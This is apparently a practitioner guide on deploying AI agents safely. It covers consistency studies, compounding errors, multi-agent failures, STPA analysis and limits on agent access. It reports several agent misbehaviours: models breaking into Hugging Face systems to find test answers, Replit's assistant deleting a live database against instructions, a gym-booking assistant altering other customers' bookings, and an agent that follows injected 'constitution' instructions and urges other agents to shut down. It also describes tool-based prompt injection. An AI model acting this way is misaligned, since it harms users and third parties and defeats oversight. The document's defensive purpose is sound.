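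The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years and ending with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as research that combines web pages and files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 tasks without known grading errors. Consistency was low across all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

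The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero wherever the developer allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to tiny rounding differences and to how busy the provider's computers are, so an adopter cannot eliminate it completely.

Office workers rarely make the same request in the same words. Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, comparable to changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Many models' results changed noticeably, although most models coped well when a tool failed or returned data in a different format. A test that uses one fixed wording will miss this, so a company should collect the different ways its staff phrase a request.

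These results look less consistent than the METR data, in which most repeated runs agreed. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. METR's take humans anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, so any given agent will consistently succeed at many of them and consistently fail at many others. GAIA and τ-bench contain more tasks that an agent can complete only some of the time. The score is also strict, since four successes out of five earn only 0.36. Variation is therefore likely to be greatest on tasks that an agent can only just do, which may also be the tasks a company is most tempted to give it.

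ASD and its partners recommend configuring agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which works only if agents are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports still don't help identify the failures. Recent models generally got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse. Referral by the agent is therefore a useful extra protection for routine, structured work, but a weak one for open-ended work.

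### Early choices that shape the rest

Sinha and colleagues found that models that answer directly make more errors when their earlier turns contain more errors. They altered the record of a model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with an error-free record but still became less accurate when it contained errors. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them.

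Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Since most current agents use reasoning models, this removes much of the worry.

It does not remove all of it, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. A reasoning model can therefore make one mistake, perform every later step correctly, and still end up with the wrong sum. Likewise, the invoice agent that merged two suppliers at step 3 may complete its next 97 steps without error, and the quarter's accounts will still be wrong.

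Early steps also matter because their order can vary. Rabanser and colleagues found that across repeated runs, agents chose much the same kinds of action but in different orders. This is often harmless, but if the invoice agent sometimes looks for a credit note before paying and sometimes afterwards, the same actions lead to different payments. A company can prevent this problem fairly easily by using the harness to fix the order of the few steps where it matters, and leaving the rest to the model.

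### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less predictable

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of errors models make when they reason for longer. It splits a model's error into bias, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, where its answer changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the paper's term for variance's share of the total error.

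The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On questions that took more reasoning or more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

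Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while errors become rarer. Suppose a model's total error is 20 points, of which 5 are variance, and a better model cuts the total to 8 without changing the variance. Incoherence rises from 25% to 63%, but the second model is still the better choice. The finding concerns the kind of errors that remain, which on long and difficult tasks tend to resemble accidents more than a consistent fault. An adopter is therefore less likely to discover them by listing the agent's known weaknesses.

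But there is also good evidence that more reasoning can make models more reliable. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in one go without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over a hundred. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every addition was equally hard, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

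These results are compatible. Giving a model more room to reason generally helps, but a model that takes unusually long over a particular question has probably run into something difficult or ambiguous. Shortening an agent's reasoning to make it more predictable would therefore be a mistake, and length is more useful as a signal. If the invoice agent normally needs eight steps for an invoice and has taken forty over one of them, a person should look at that invoice.

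Repeating a task and combining the answers can reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of o4-mini over several attempts, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. The erratic agent from the earlier example, which is right four times out of five on every request, would be right 94% of the time if it took a majority vote over five independent attempts, while the consistent agent would not improve. This works only before the agent acts, because actions such as paying an invoice can't be averaged. A company can have an agent draft its plan several times without access to the payment system, and send the invoice to the clerk if the drafts disagree.

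Developers have since replaced the o4-mini and GPT-5 models used in the experiments, and the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested are no longer the latest. The numbers of steps are certainly out of date. Consistency is more likely to stay low, because it changed little over two years while accuracy rose a great deal.

### Chains too long to review

If a reviewer needs half a minute for each step, a hundred steps take 50 minutes and two thousand take nearly 17 hours. At that point, using the agent may save the company no time over doing the job by hand. The record is also hard to read because, as ASD and its partners note, much of it is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. Even after reading all of it, a reviewer would still have to judge whether the agent's written reasoning reflects what led to its actions, which is a question for monitoring.

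For many tasks, nobody needs to read through the agent's steps because the result is easy to check. A clerk can compare the total of the agent's payments with the bank statement in a minute, however many steps the agent took. A long chain of steps is a serious problem when the result can look right but be wrong, as with a contract summary, or when the harm happens along the way. For example, an agent might email confidential prices to the wrong supplier and then produce a correct total.

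Where someone can check intermediate results, splitting the job gives the reviewer less to read at once and keeps an error in one part from carrying over into the next. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right and may try the whole job twice, at least one attempt will be free of errors 60% of the time. If the company instead divides the job into four parts of 25 steps, checks each result and allows two attempts at each part, the job succeeds 82% of the time.

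Zhao's experiment suggests the real gain may be larger. When the model received sums 25 to 48 as a new job, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate dropped back to that of a short job. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that removing earlier turns from the record stopped old errors from producing new ones. Both findings favour starting each part of the task afresh and carrying over only the checked result. To do this, a person or program must be able to tell a right intermediate value from a wrong one, and the company must be able to undo a failed attempt before the agent makes another.

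### Rising success rates

Estimates of what agents can do go out of date quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task at which leading agents succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remains fast where a computer can check the answer but is slower where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

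OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for real work in the company's own laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

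These figures allow a rough test of the half-life formula. Under the formula, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so 46% on tasks of about three hours predicts 21% on tasks of about six. The agents achieved 35%. For March, the formula predicts 5%, and they achieved 13%. Success falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate implies, as it did in the later work on METR's data. But the two bands contain different tasks, and researchers presumably choose which long tasks to hand over, so the result does not show that any one agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task.

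The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. An adopter who knew only that an agent handles 46% of three-hour tasks would greatly underestimate the first rate and overestimate the second. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to developing AI. An average from somebody else's work is a reason to try an agent, but a company can learn how well the agent will do on its own tasks only by testing it on them.

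### Rare and severe failures behind a good average

A success rate counts every failure equally, whether the agent gives up and reports that it could not find an order or deletes the order database. Most failed tasks waste some time and do no other harm, which is another reason not to read the 37% from the step formula as a 63% chance of damage. A harmful run can also count as a success. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were looking for the answers to a test, and a scoring program that checked only the answers would have given them credit.

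Rabanser and colleagues measured rule-breaking separately from success. On τ-bench, they checked whether agents changed bookings without authority, charged the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers persuade them to break the airline's policy. Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, which counts against the idea that more capable agents are simply more dangerous. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model. An AI model checked for violations, however, and may have missed some.

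The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average. They mention three failures outside the laboratory, though these do not show how often such failures happen. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice.

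Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal rare disastrous failures. τ-bench gives each model 26 tasks and five attempts at each, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent does something disastrous once in a thousand runs, there is an 88% chance that it will not happen in any of the 130. An agent could therefore get a clean result on a benchmark of this size and still fail too often for any accounts department to accept. The number of trials needed to justify giving an agent more autonomy is a question for the testing stage.

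A better agent can cause more serious incidents because people give it more to do. Suppose a company's first invoice agent completes 60% of its jobs, does serious harm in one job out of 1,000, and gets 100 jobs a month. The company can expect about one serious incident every ten months. The next agent completes 90% of its jobs and is half as likely to do serious harm in each one, so the company gives it 2,000 jobs a month. The company can now expect about one serious incident a month.

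## Finding the failures that arise when agents interact

A company with 2,000 invoices a month may divide the work among several agents, so that one plans, another retrieves documents and a third makes the payments. ASD and its partners use a similar arrangement in their scenario for structural risk, which ends in a cascading failure, where a fault in one part causes faults in others until the whole system stops working properly.

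The agencies blame the system's interconnected structure, not any single bug. This slightly understates the role of faulty parts in their own example, which begins with a small flaw in how the agents are coordinated and later involves a bad tool. But even without such flaws, three agents that each passed their tests can still fail together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where autonomous AI needs human judgement, points out that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers when every component works as designed.

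### From a vague request to a wrong payment

If the agencies' scenario involved invoices, the planning agent might ask the retrieval agent for "the terms" of a supplier's contract, which could mean the price, the discount or the payment date. The retrieval agent finds part of the answer and replies with two questions. The planning agent revises its plan and sends out new subtasks, some just as vague. Each agent does something reasonable with an unclear task, but the amount of work grows.

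When agents hand tasks to one another, whether the load keeps growing depends on how many further tasks each hand-off creates. If the average is 1.2, for example, the load is about six times the original in the tenth round (1.2^10) and about 38 times in the twentieth. If the average is 0.8, the original request leads to about five tasks in total and then the work stops. The growth is hard to spot early because after two rounds at 1.2 the load has risen by less than half.

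A fixed limit on rounds, tool calls or spending stops the growth whatever the average is, and the agencies recommend controls that interrupt long-running tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in live systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries.

By now the document store is overloaded and returns only half the contract. The retrieval agent fills the gap with a 2% discount, which is common in such contracts but absent from this one. The execution agent receives the figure with no sign that it is a guess, calculates the deduction correctly and underpays the supplier.

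An agent trusts another when it acts on the other's message without checking it, and this trust passes along the chain. If the execution agent trusts the retrieval agent, and the retrieval agent accepts whatever a search tool returns, the execution agent in effect trusts the search tool, though nobody at the company decided it should. In the agencies' scenario, a malicious or badly configured tool sends harmful instructions to one agent, and they spread from there. The agencies want agents to authenticate their messages to one another. This keeps out impostors but doesn't catch mistakes by legitimate agents, such as the 2% that the retrieval agent did send.

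When the supplier complains, the planning agent's log shows a completed plan, the retrieval agent's log shows an answer and the execution agent's log shows a valid instruction. Someone has to combine all three to find where the 2% first appeared, so the agencies recommend a unified log of everything that agents send one another. Researchers are also building programs that look for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several, including a model called AgenTracer. Its developers trained it partly on runs in which they had inserted faults, so they knew the cause of each failure. These programs mostly work from the record of the run and ignore which agents can communicate with one another.

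Even a perfect trace would not establish who is responsible for the underpayment. It could be the person who wrote the vague instructions, the developer who left out a field for the source of each figure, or whoever runs the document store. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem as accountability diffusion. A company can reduce it by naming one owner for the whole arrangement, as well as an owner for each agent.

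### What researchers found in failed runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs on seven multi-agent frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They analysed 150 of them closely to build a list of 14 failure types, then used an LLM to label many more runs. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. These groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of the failures in a smaller set of just over 200 runs.

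The largest group of failures comes mostly from how the agents are set up. It includes agents that disobey the task's specification, repeat steps or lose the conversation history. A company can therefore prevent some multi-agent failures by writing clearer roles and instructions. The second group includes agents that fail to ask for clarification or ignore what another agent tells them. Each group's share of failures was measured in research frameworks and may not carry over to office products.

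Discussion among agents can also make a good answer worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked over several rounds on medical questions, coding, finance and other tasks. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, for example because they agreed too early or dropped a correct minority answer. Isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. Because the study covered only failed runs, it cannot show how often discussion corrects a wrong first answer.

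*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The second case closely resembles the invented 2% discount.

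*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to disrupt a small group of agents. The agents had email accounts, chat servers and broad control over their own virtual machines. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did this for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That many tokens cost little, but the loop had no end point, and Flux had also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. Agents that call expensive services could run up a large bill in the same way.

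In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in a document that the researcher could edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash followed them and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent unprompted, so harmful instructions can start to spread without further effort by the attacker.

Agents can also use the same connections to warn each other. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. Another agent refused to publish a fake system alert containing hidden instructions for other agents. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and reported individual cases, so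 their study shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often.

### Whether agents can check one another

The agencies advise organisations to use redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. For example, if 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong and a checking agent catches 80% of those errors, 1% of the outputs will contain undetected errors.

That assumes the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that the checker shares half the errors and so never catches them, perhaps because both agents misread the same contract clause in the same way. Those errors leave 2.5% of outputs wrong. The checker catches 80% of the other half, which leaves another 0.5%. In total, 3% of outputs are still wrong, so the checker has removed 40% of the errors instead of 80%.

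Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. In this example, a second one reduces the remaining errors from 3% to 2.6% at best, and no number of them can get below 2.5%. A simple program that compares each payment with the original order might catch only half of all errors, but if it also catches half of the errors the agents share, adding it to the first checker leaves 1.5%. The agencies' advice therefore works well only if the checkers tend to make different mistakes. The agencies do not state this condition for redundant agents, although they separately recommend confirming critical points against multiple sources.

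Two agents, Doug and Mira, are an example of correlated errors. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rejected the claim, and one praised the other's refusal as "good redundancy". But both relied on confirmation from the chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email had been true. The agents reached the right conclusion, but their agreement added almost no evidence for it, because they ran on the same model and trusted the same account.

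The 80% in the illustration may also be optimistic. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that when agents checked or debated each other's work, their factual error rate was on average 22.7% lower than a single agent's. The largest reduction was 31.4%, on financial analysis, where structured numbers are easier to verify. The average reduction would lower the illustration's 5% to about 3.9%.

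The evidence that mixing models helps is weak, so using a different model for the checker may not fix the problem. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Teams with a coordinating agent did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than similar teams made up only of the stronger model. Teams of equals did 2 points better, largely because they included the stronger model. The experiment measured overall success, not the ability to catch errors, so a different model may still help with checking. But giving the checker different information, such as the bank's own record, is probably the better first step.

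### When several agents outperform one

Kim and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of ways to arrange agents. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget. In the independent arrangement, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the hybrid arrangement, agents had a coordinator but could also message each other.

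| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Debate among equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. The figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that failed, the ratio to a single agent was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply a ratio of about 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for agents with a coordinator. A coordinator seems to contain errors better than no coordination, but adopters should not expect it to cut wrong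 answers to a quarter.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams only 17.0% to 34.6%. In one example, a single agent crafted an item in three steps, whereas a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see.

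Having agents debate as equals raised success on common office tasks only from 62.9% to 66.4%. Teams of agents did slightly worse than single agents at fixing software. Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only 37% of the variation in success rates.

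The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but the results may understate what teams can do. Attempts averaged 4,800 tokens, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning, and a company willing to pay for more computing may see larger gains. On the other hand, the models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can do more tasks alone, so if the 45% threshold still holds, teams are now worth using on fewer tasks.

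*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that dividing a job among agents provides no redundancy, because every part has to be right. The probabilities multiply as they do over the steps of a long task, so five agents that are each right 95% of the time get the whole job right only 77% of the time. A company should not count a division of labour among agents as a safeguard unless something also checks the hand-offs.

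### Agents with different owners

The three invoice agents all work for one company. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents fail despite having the same goal, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. If the printing firm also used an agent to dispute deductions, the two sides' agents could come into conflict. If several printers used agents to set prices, the agents might collude to keep prices high.

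Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors behind such failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security. Network effects are probably the most relevant to an office system, since they include errors that spread and agents that fail together because they are alike. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops like the one between Ash and Flux.

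In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues still described systems of advanced agents as rare. A year later, according to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in the first weeks of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

The failures to expect change when agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares agents that keep their information private with the shared systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. Private agents have no shared conversation history to lose. But failing to ask for clarification, or distorting the scope of a task when passing it on, causes more trouble between agents with different owners. The company also cannot expect to read another owner's logs, so it is easier to start with agents that all belong to one owner.

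### Analysing a refund system with STPA

The agencies recommend looking for such failures in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen even if no component breaks. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what, list the unsafe control actions and work out how each could occur. They then derive constraints. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) emphasises that each constraint can be traced to a specific hazard and loss.

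Suppose an online shop uses two agents for refunds. The case agent reads a customer's complaint and decides whether the shop owes a refund. If it does, the payment agent instructs the payment provider to send the money.

The shop wants to avoid two losses: paying money it does not owe, and failing to pay a customer what it owes. The next step is to lay out the control structure as a diagram or a table.

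| Controller | Controls | Instruction | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support manager | Case agent | Refund policy | Weekly report |
| Case agent | Payment agent | Refund order | "Paid" or "not confirmed" |
| Payment agent | Payment provider | Payment request | Confirmation, sometimes late |

STPA then asks four questions about each instruction. For the refund order, the unsafe control actions might be:

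- The case agent sends no order although the shop owes a refund.
- It sends a second order for a refund that is already on its way.
- It sends the order too early, before the warehouse has confirmed the return.
- It stops too soon, after the first of two part-refunds.

The second of these could happen as follows. The provider takes up to a day to confirm a payment, as its contract allows. The payment agent waits one minute and truthfully reports "not confirmed", which the case agent is instructed to treat as unpaid. The customer writes again to ask where the money is. The case agent finds a valid claim with no recorded payment and sends a new order. The payment agent receives a valid order from an agent it trusts, so it pays, and the customer gets the money twice.

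Nothing has malfunctioned. Each agent would have passed a test on its own, and the weekly report would show two approved refunds. The fault lies in what "not confirmed" means on each side of the hand-off. From this one scenario, the shop can derive four constraints:

- The case agent must not send a new order while an earlier one for the same claim is unresolved.
- Every order must carry a claim number, and the payment system must refuse to pay any claim number twice.
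- Refunds must never add up to more than the customer paid.
- The manager must receive an alert about any payment that is still unconfirmed after a day.

The shop should enforce the first three in the harness or the payment system. The second would have to allow for partial refunds, for example by giving each part its own number.

The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, which extends the analysis to security. In this example, a dishonest customer who noticed the delay could write several times in the first hour to collect several refunds. The constraints above would also prevent this.

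Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) is the companion method for investigating past accidents. An investigator using CAST asks what information each controller had, why its action made sense at the time, and which constraint was missing. An investigator who asked only which agent made the mistake would probably blame the case agent and rewrite its instructions. With CAST, the investigator would also examine the manager's role, because a weekly report that listed refunds by claim would have revealed the duplicate.

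### What STPA costs and whether it works for agents

The refund system has three instructions, so STPA's four questions produce twelve items to consider, which a few people who know the system could probably work through in an afternoon. The work grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents can all instruct one another, there are 90 links and 360 items to consider before anyone starts tracing causes. The 2025 paper on the LLM-integrated framework describes the documents as a burden even for a team building a five-component system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) concludes that the effort the method requires, rather than its value, limits its use.

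The result also depends on who does the analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that experts' subjective opinions can make STPA inconsistent or biased. An LLM can draft much of the paperwork, but it may overlook the same problems as the agents it analyses, particularly if the agents run on the same model.

STPA relies on an accurate picture of who controls what, which goes out of date when an agent creates sub-agents or chooses new tools while it runs. The company can either forbid such changes or repeat the relevant part of the analysis whenever it permits one.

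Some evidence suggests that STPA finds real problems in AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted the method to AI and found that it could reveal potential sources of harm in both development and operation. The adaptation had to deal with opaque systems, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an LLM-based safety tool and found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a report sent out with unresolved validation errors.

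The agencies offer no results from organisations that used STPA on agents, so it is unclear whether finding plausible hazards this way prevents accidents. These two papers also do not establish that STPA works better than a good engineer with a checklist. The case for using it on a small system is that it takes an afternoon and examines the hand-offs between agents, which tests of individual agents miss. For a large system, a company should start with the links that can move money or delete data. It should also ask whether it needs so many agents, because removing one is the easiest way to shorten the analysis.

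## Choosing the first tasks and limiting what the agent can reach

Removing an agent makes a system easier to analyse, so a company should first ask whether it needs the agent at all. ASD and its partners suggest considering a full range of solutions for repetitive work, including getting rid of processes that have little value. They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They do not put these recommendations in order, but together with later advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they make a usable procedure:

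1. Ask whether the task should exist and whether ordinary software could do it.
2. Decide how much autonomy the task needs.
3. Rate each action by its impact, the likelihood of error and its reversibility.
4. List everything the agent could reach with the access it would hold.
5. Go ahead, leave the task to people, or narrow the task or the access and rate it again.

### Working through the steps

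If someone can write down all the rules for a task, it probably doesn't need an agent. In its May 2026 post on the joint guidance, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC asks readers whether they could simplify a process, remove it or automate it in a lower-risk way. For example, if a clerk copies sales figures from one system to another every Friday, a short script can do it the same way each time. A coding agent could write the script, and after a person has reviewed it, the script can run each week without an agent's unpredictability. If nobody uses the copied figures, the company can stop copying them.

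In interim guidance from August 2026, the NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose controls (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). The last step to full autonomy often adds little. If a clerk takes five minutes to answer a letter and an agent's draft cuts that to one, letting the agent send the letter saves at most one more minute, and the company loses the clerk's check.

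The ratings should apply to actions rather than whole tasks, because one task can include very different actions. "Deal with this complaint" might mean reading an order, writing to the customer and issuing a refund. As a rough guide, if the agent saves an amount s on each item and an error costs L, it saves money overall only if its error rate is below s/L. An agent that saves £1 per document breaks even if it misfiles one in ten and each mistake costs £10 of searching. For payments, where the agent might save £3 each time but a wrong payment costs £3,000 on average, the break-even rate is one error in a thousand.

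That calculation covers accidental mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying. If a malicious message fools the agent once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent, 300 messages have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If an agent reads material from outsiders, it is safer to assume that an attack will eventually work and to decide based on the harm it could do. A company should also reject any action with severe and irreversible effects, however unlikely an error seems, because it can't run enough tests to measure very rare failures.

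An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose with the access it holds. The NCSC includes the agent's credentials in this, such as access keys and logged-in sessions, and tells organisations to consider indirect access too. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll system could still get in if it can read a mailbox that receives the system's password-reset messages.

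### Why "low-risk" depends on access

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

The assistant caused harm during a task most people would call low-risk, booking a gym class, because it could change other customers' entries. If it had been able to change only its user's bookings, within the gym's rules, the worst result would have been a place in the wrong class.

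A task that sounds sensitive can also carry little risk if the agent's access is limited. An agent looking for duplicate payments can do little damage if it reads a copy of last month's payment records, with the account numbers removed, and gives a clerk a list of suspected duplicates. A company should therefore rate the task and the access together, and repeat the rating when either changes. If a vendor's update adds web browsing to a document-sorting agent, the risk goes up even though the task is the same.

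### Three tasks compared

The table applies the procedure to three common proposals. The ratings are illustrative and are for a company that has not yet tested the agents on its own work.

| | Sorting internal documents | Answering customers | Approving payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Enough where documents follow a pattern | Enough for order tracking and opening hours | Enough where invoice, order and delivery record agree |
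| Autonomy needed | Labels documents without asking | Drafts replies | Recommends a decision |
| Impact of an error | Low | Medium | High |
| Likelihood of an error | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reversibility | High | Low after sending | Low after the money leaves |
| Access needed | One folder | Help pages and the current message | Copies of the relevant records |
| Verdict | Good first task | Good first task as drafting only | Unsuitable, but the agent can prepare the case |

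Sorting documents is a good first task only if the agent's access is narrow. It should not be able to delete files, send email or use the internet, and the folder should exclude personnel and legal files. Moving files is riskier than it looks, because a confidential document placed in a shared folder becomes visible to everyone who can open that folder, and moving it back doesn't undo the exposure. The company can avoid this by letting the agent label files without moving them, so that a mistake leads to a few minutes of searching.

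Customer messages come from strangers, so the agent will sometimes receive malicious ones, and the company cannot take back a reply once the customer has read it. Having the agent draft replies for staff to send deals with both problems fairly well. Letting it look up accounts is riskier. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent sorts customers' requests and retrieves account information, and the organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises that component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the company later lets the agent look up accounts, each lookup should reach only the record of the customer who is asking.

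Approving payments is also unsuitable as a first task because approval is itself a safeguard against error and fraud. Most of the work doesn't need an agent. Suppose a company has 2,000 invoices a month, and simple matching software can clear 1,700 of them. The other 300 take a clerk five minutes each, or 25 hours in total. If an agent collects the emails and drafts a recommendation, cutting the clerk's time to two minutes per invoice, the total falls to ten hours. The company saves 15 hours a month without giving the agent access to any money.

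### How one minor tool opened the whole procurement system

In the joint guidance's example, a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts relies on a low-risk tool, which an attacker takes over. Suppose the tool looks up exchange rates. It holds no money or secrets, so a reviewer who judged it by its function would probably approve it quickly. The agencies do not specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's privileges, but there are two likely ways. The model processes the tool's reply as text, so the attacker can add an instruction to the exchange rate. Or, if the tool runs in the same environment as the agent, the attacker's code may be able to read the agent's access keys.

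The attacker can now both alter contracts and approve payments, which is worse than either power alone. They could change a supplier's price and bank details in the contract, then submit a matching invoice. A clerk who compared the two would find nothing wrong. Other agents that rely on the procurement agent would also act on the approval.

A company assessing the exchange-rate tool's access therefore has to count everything an attacker using the tool could reach through the agent. To review any tool properly, the company has to ask what would happen if the tool returned the worst possible reply.

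### Redesigning the procurement agent

The redesign first removes the agent's permission to change contracts and approve payments. The agent can still read contracts and prepare payments. Several controls then enforce these limits.

The agent gets its own identity instead of using the finance manager's account. The payment system can then reject every approval from that identity, and the company can disable the identity without locking out the manager. A separate identity does not stop the agent from following a malicious instruction, so the other controls have to address that risk.

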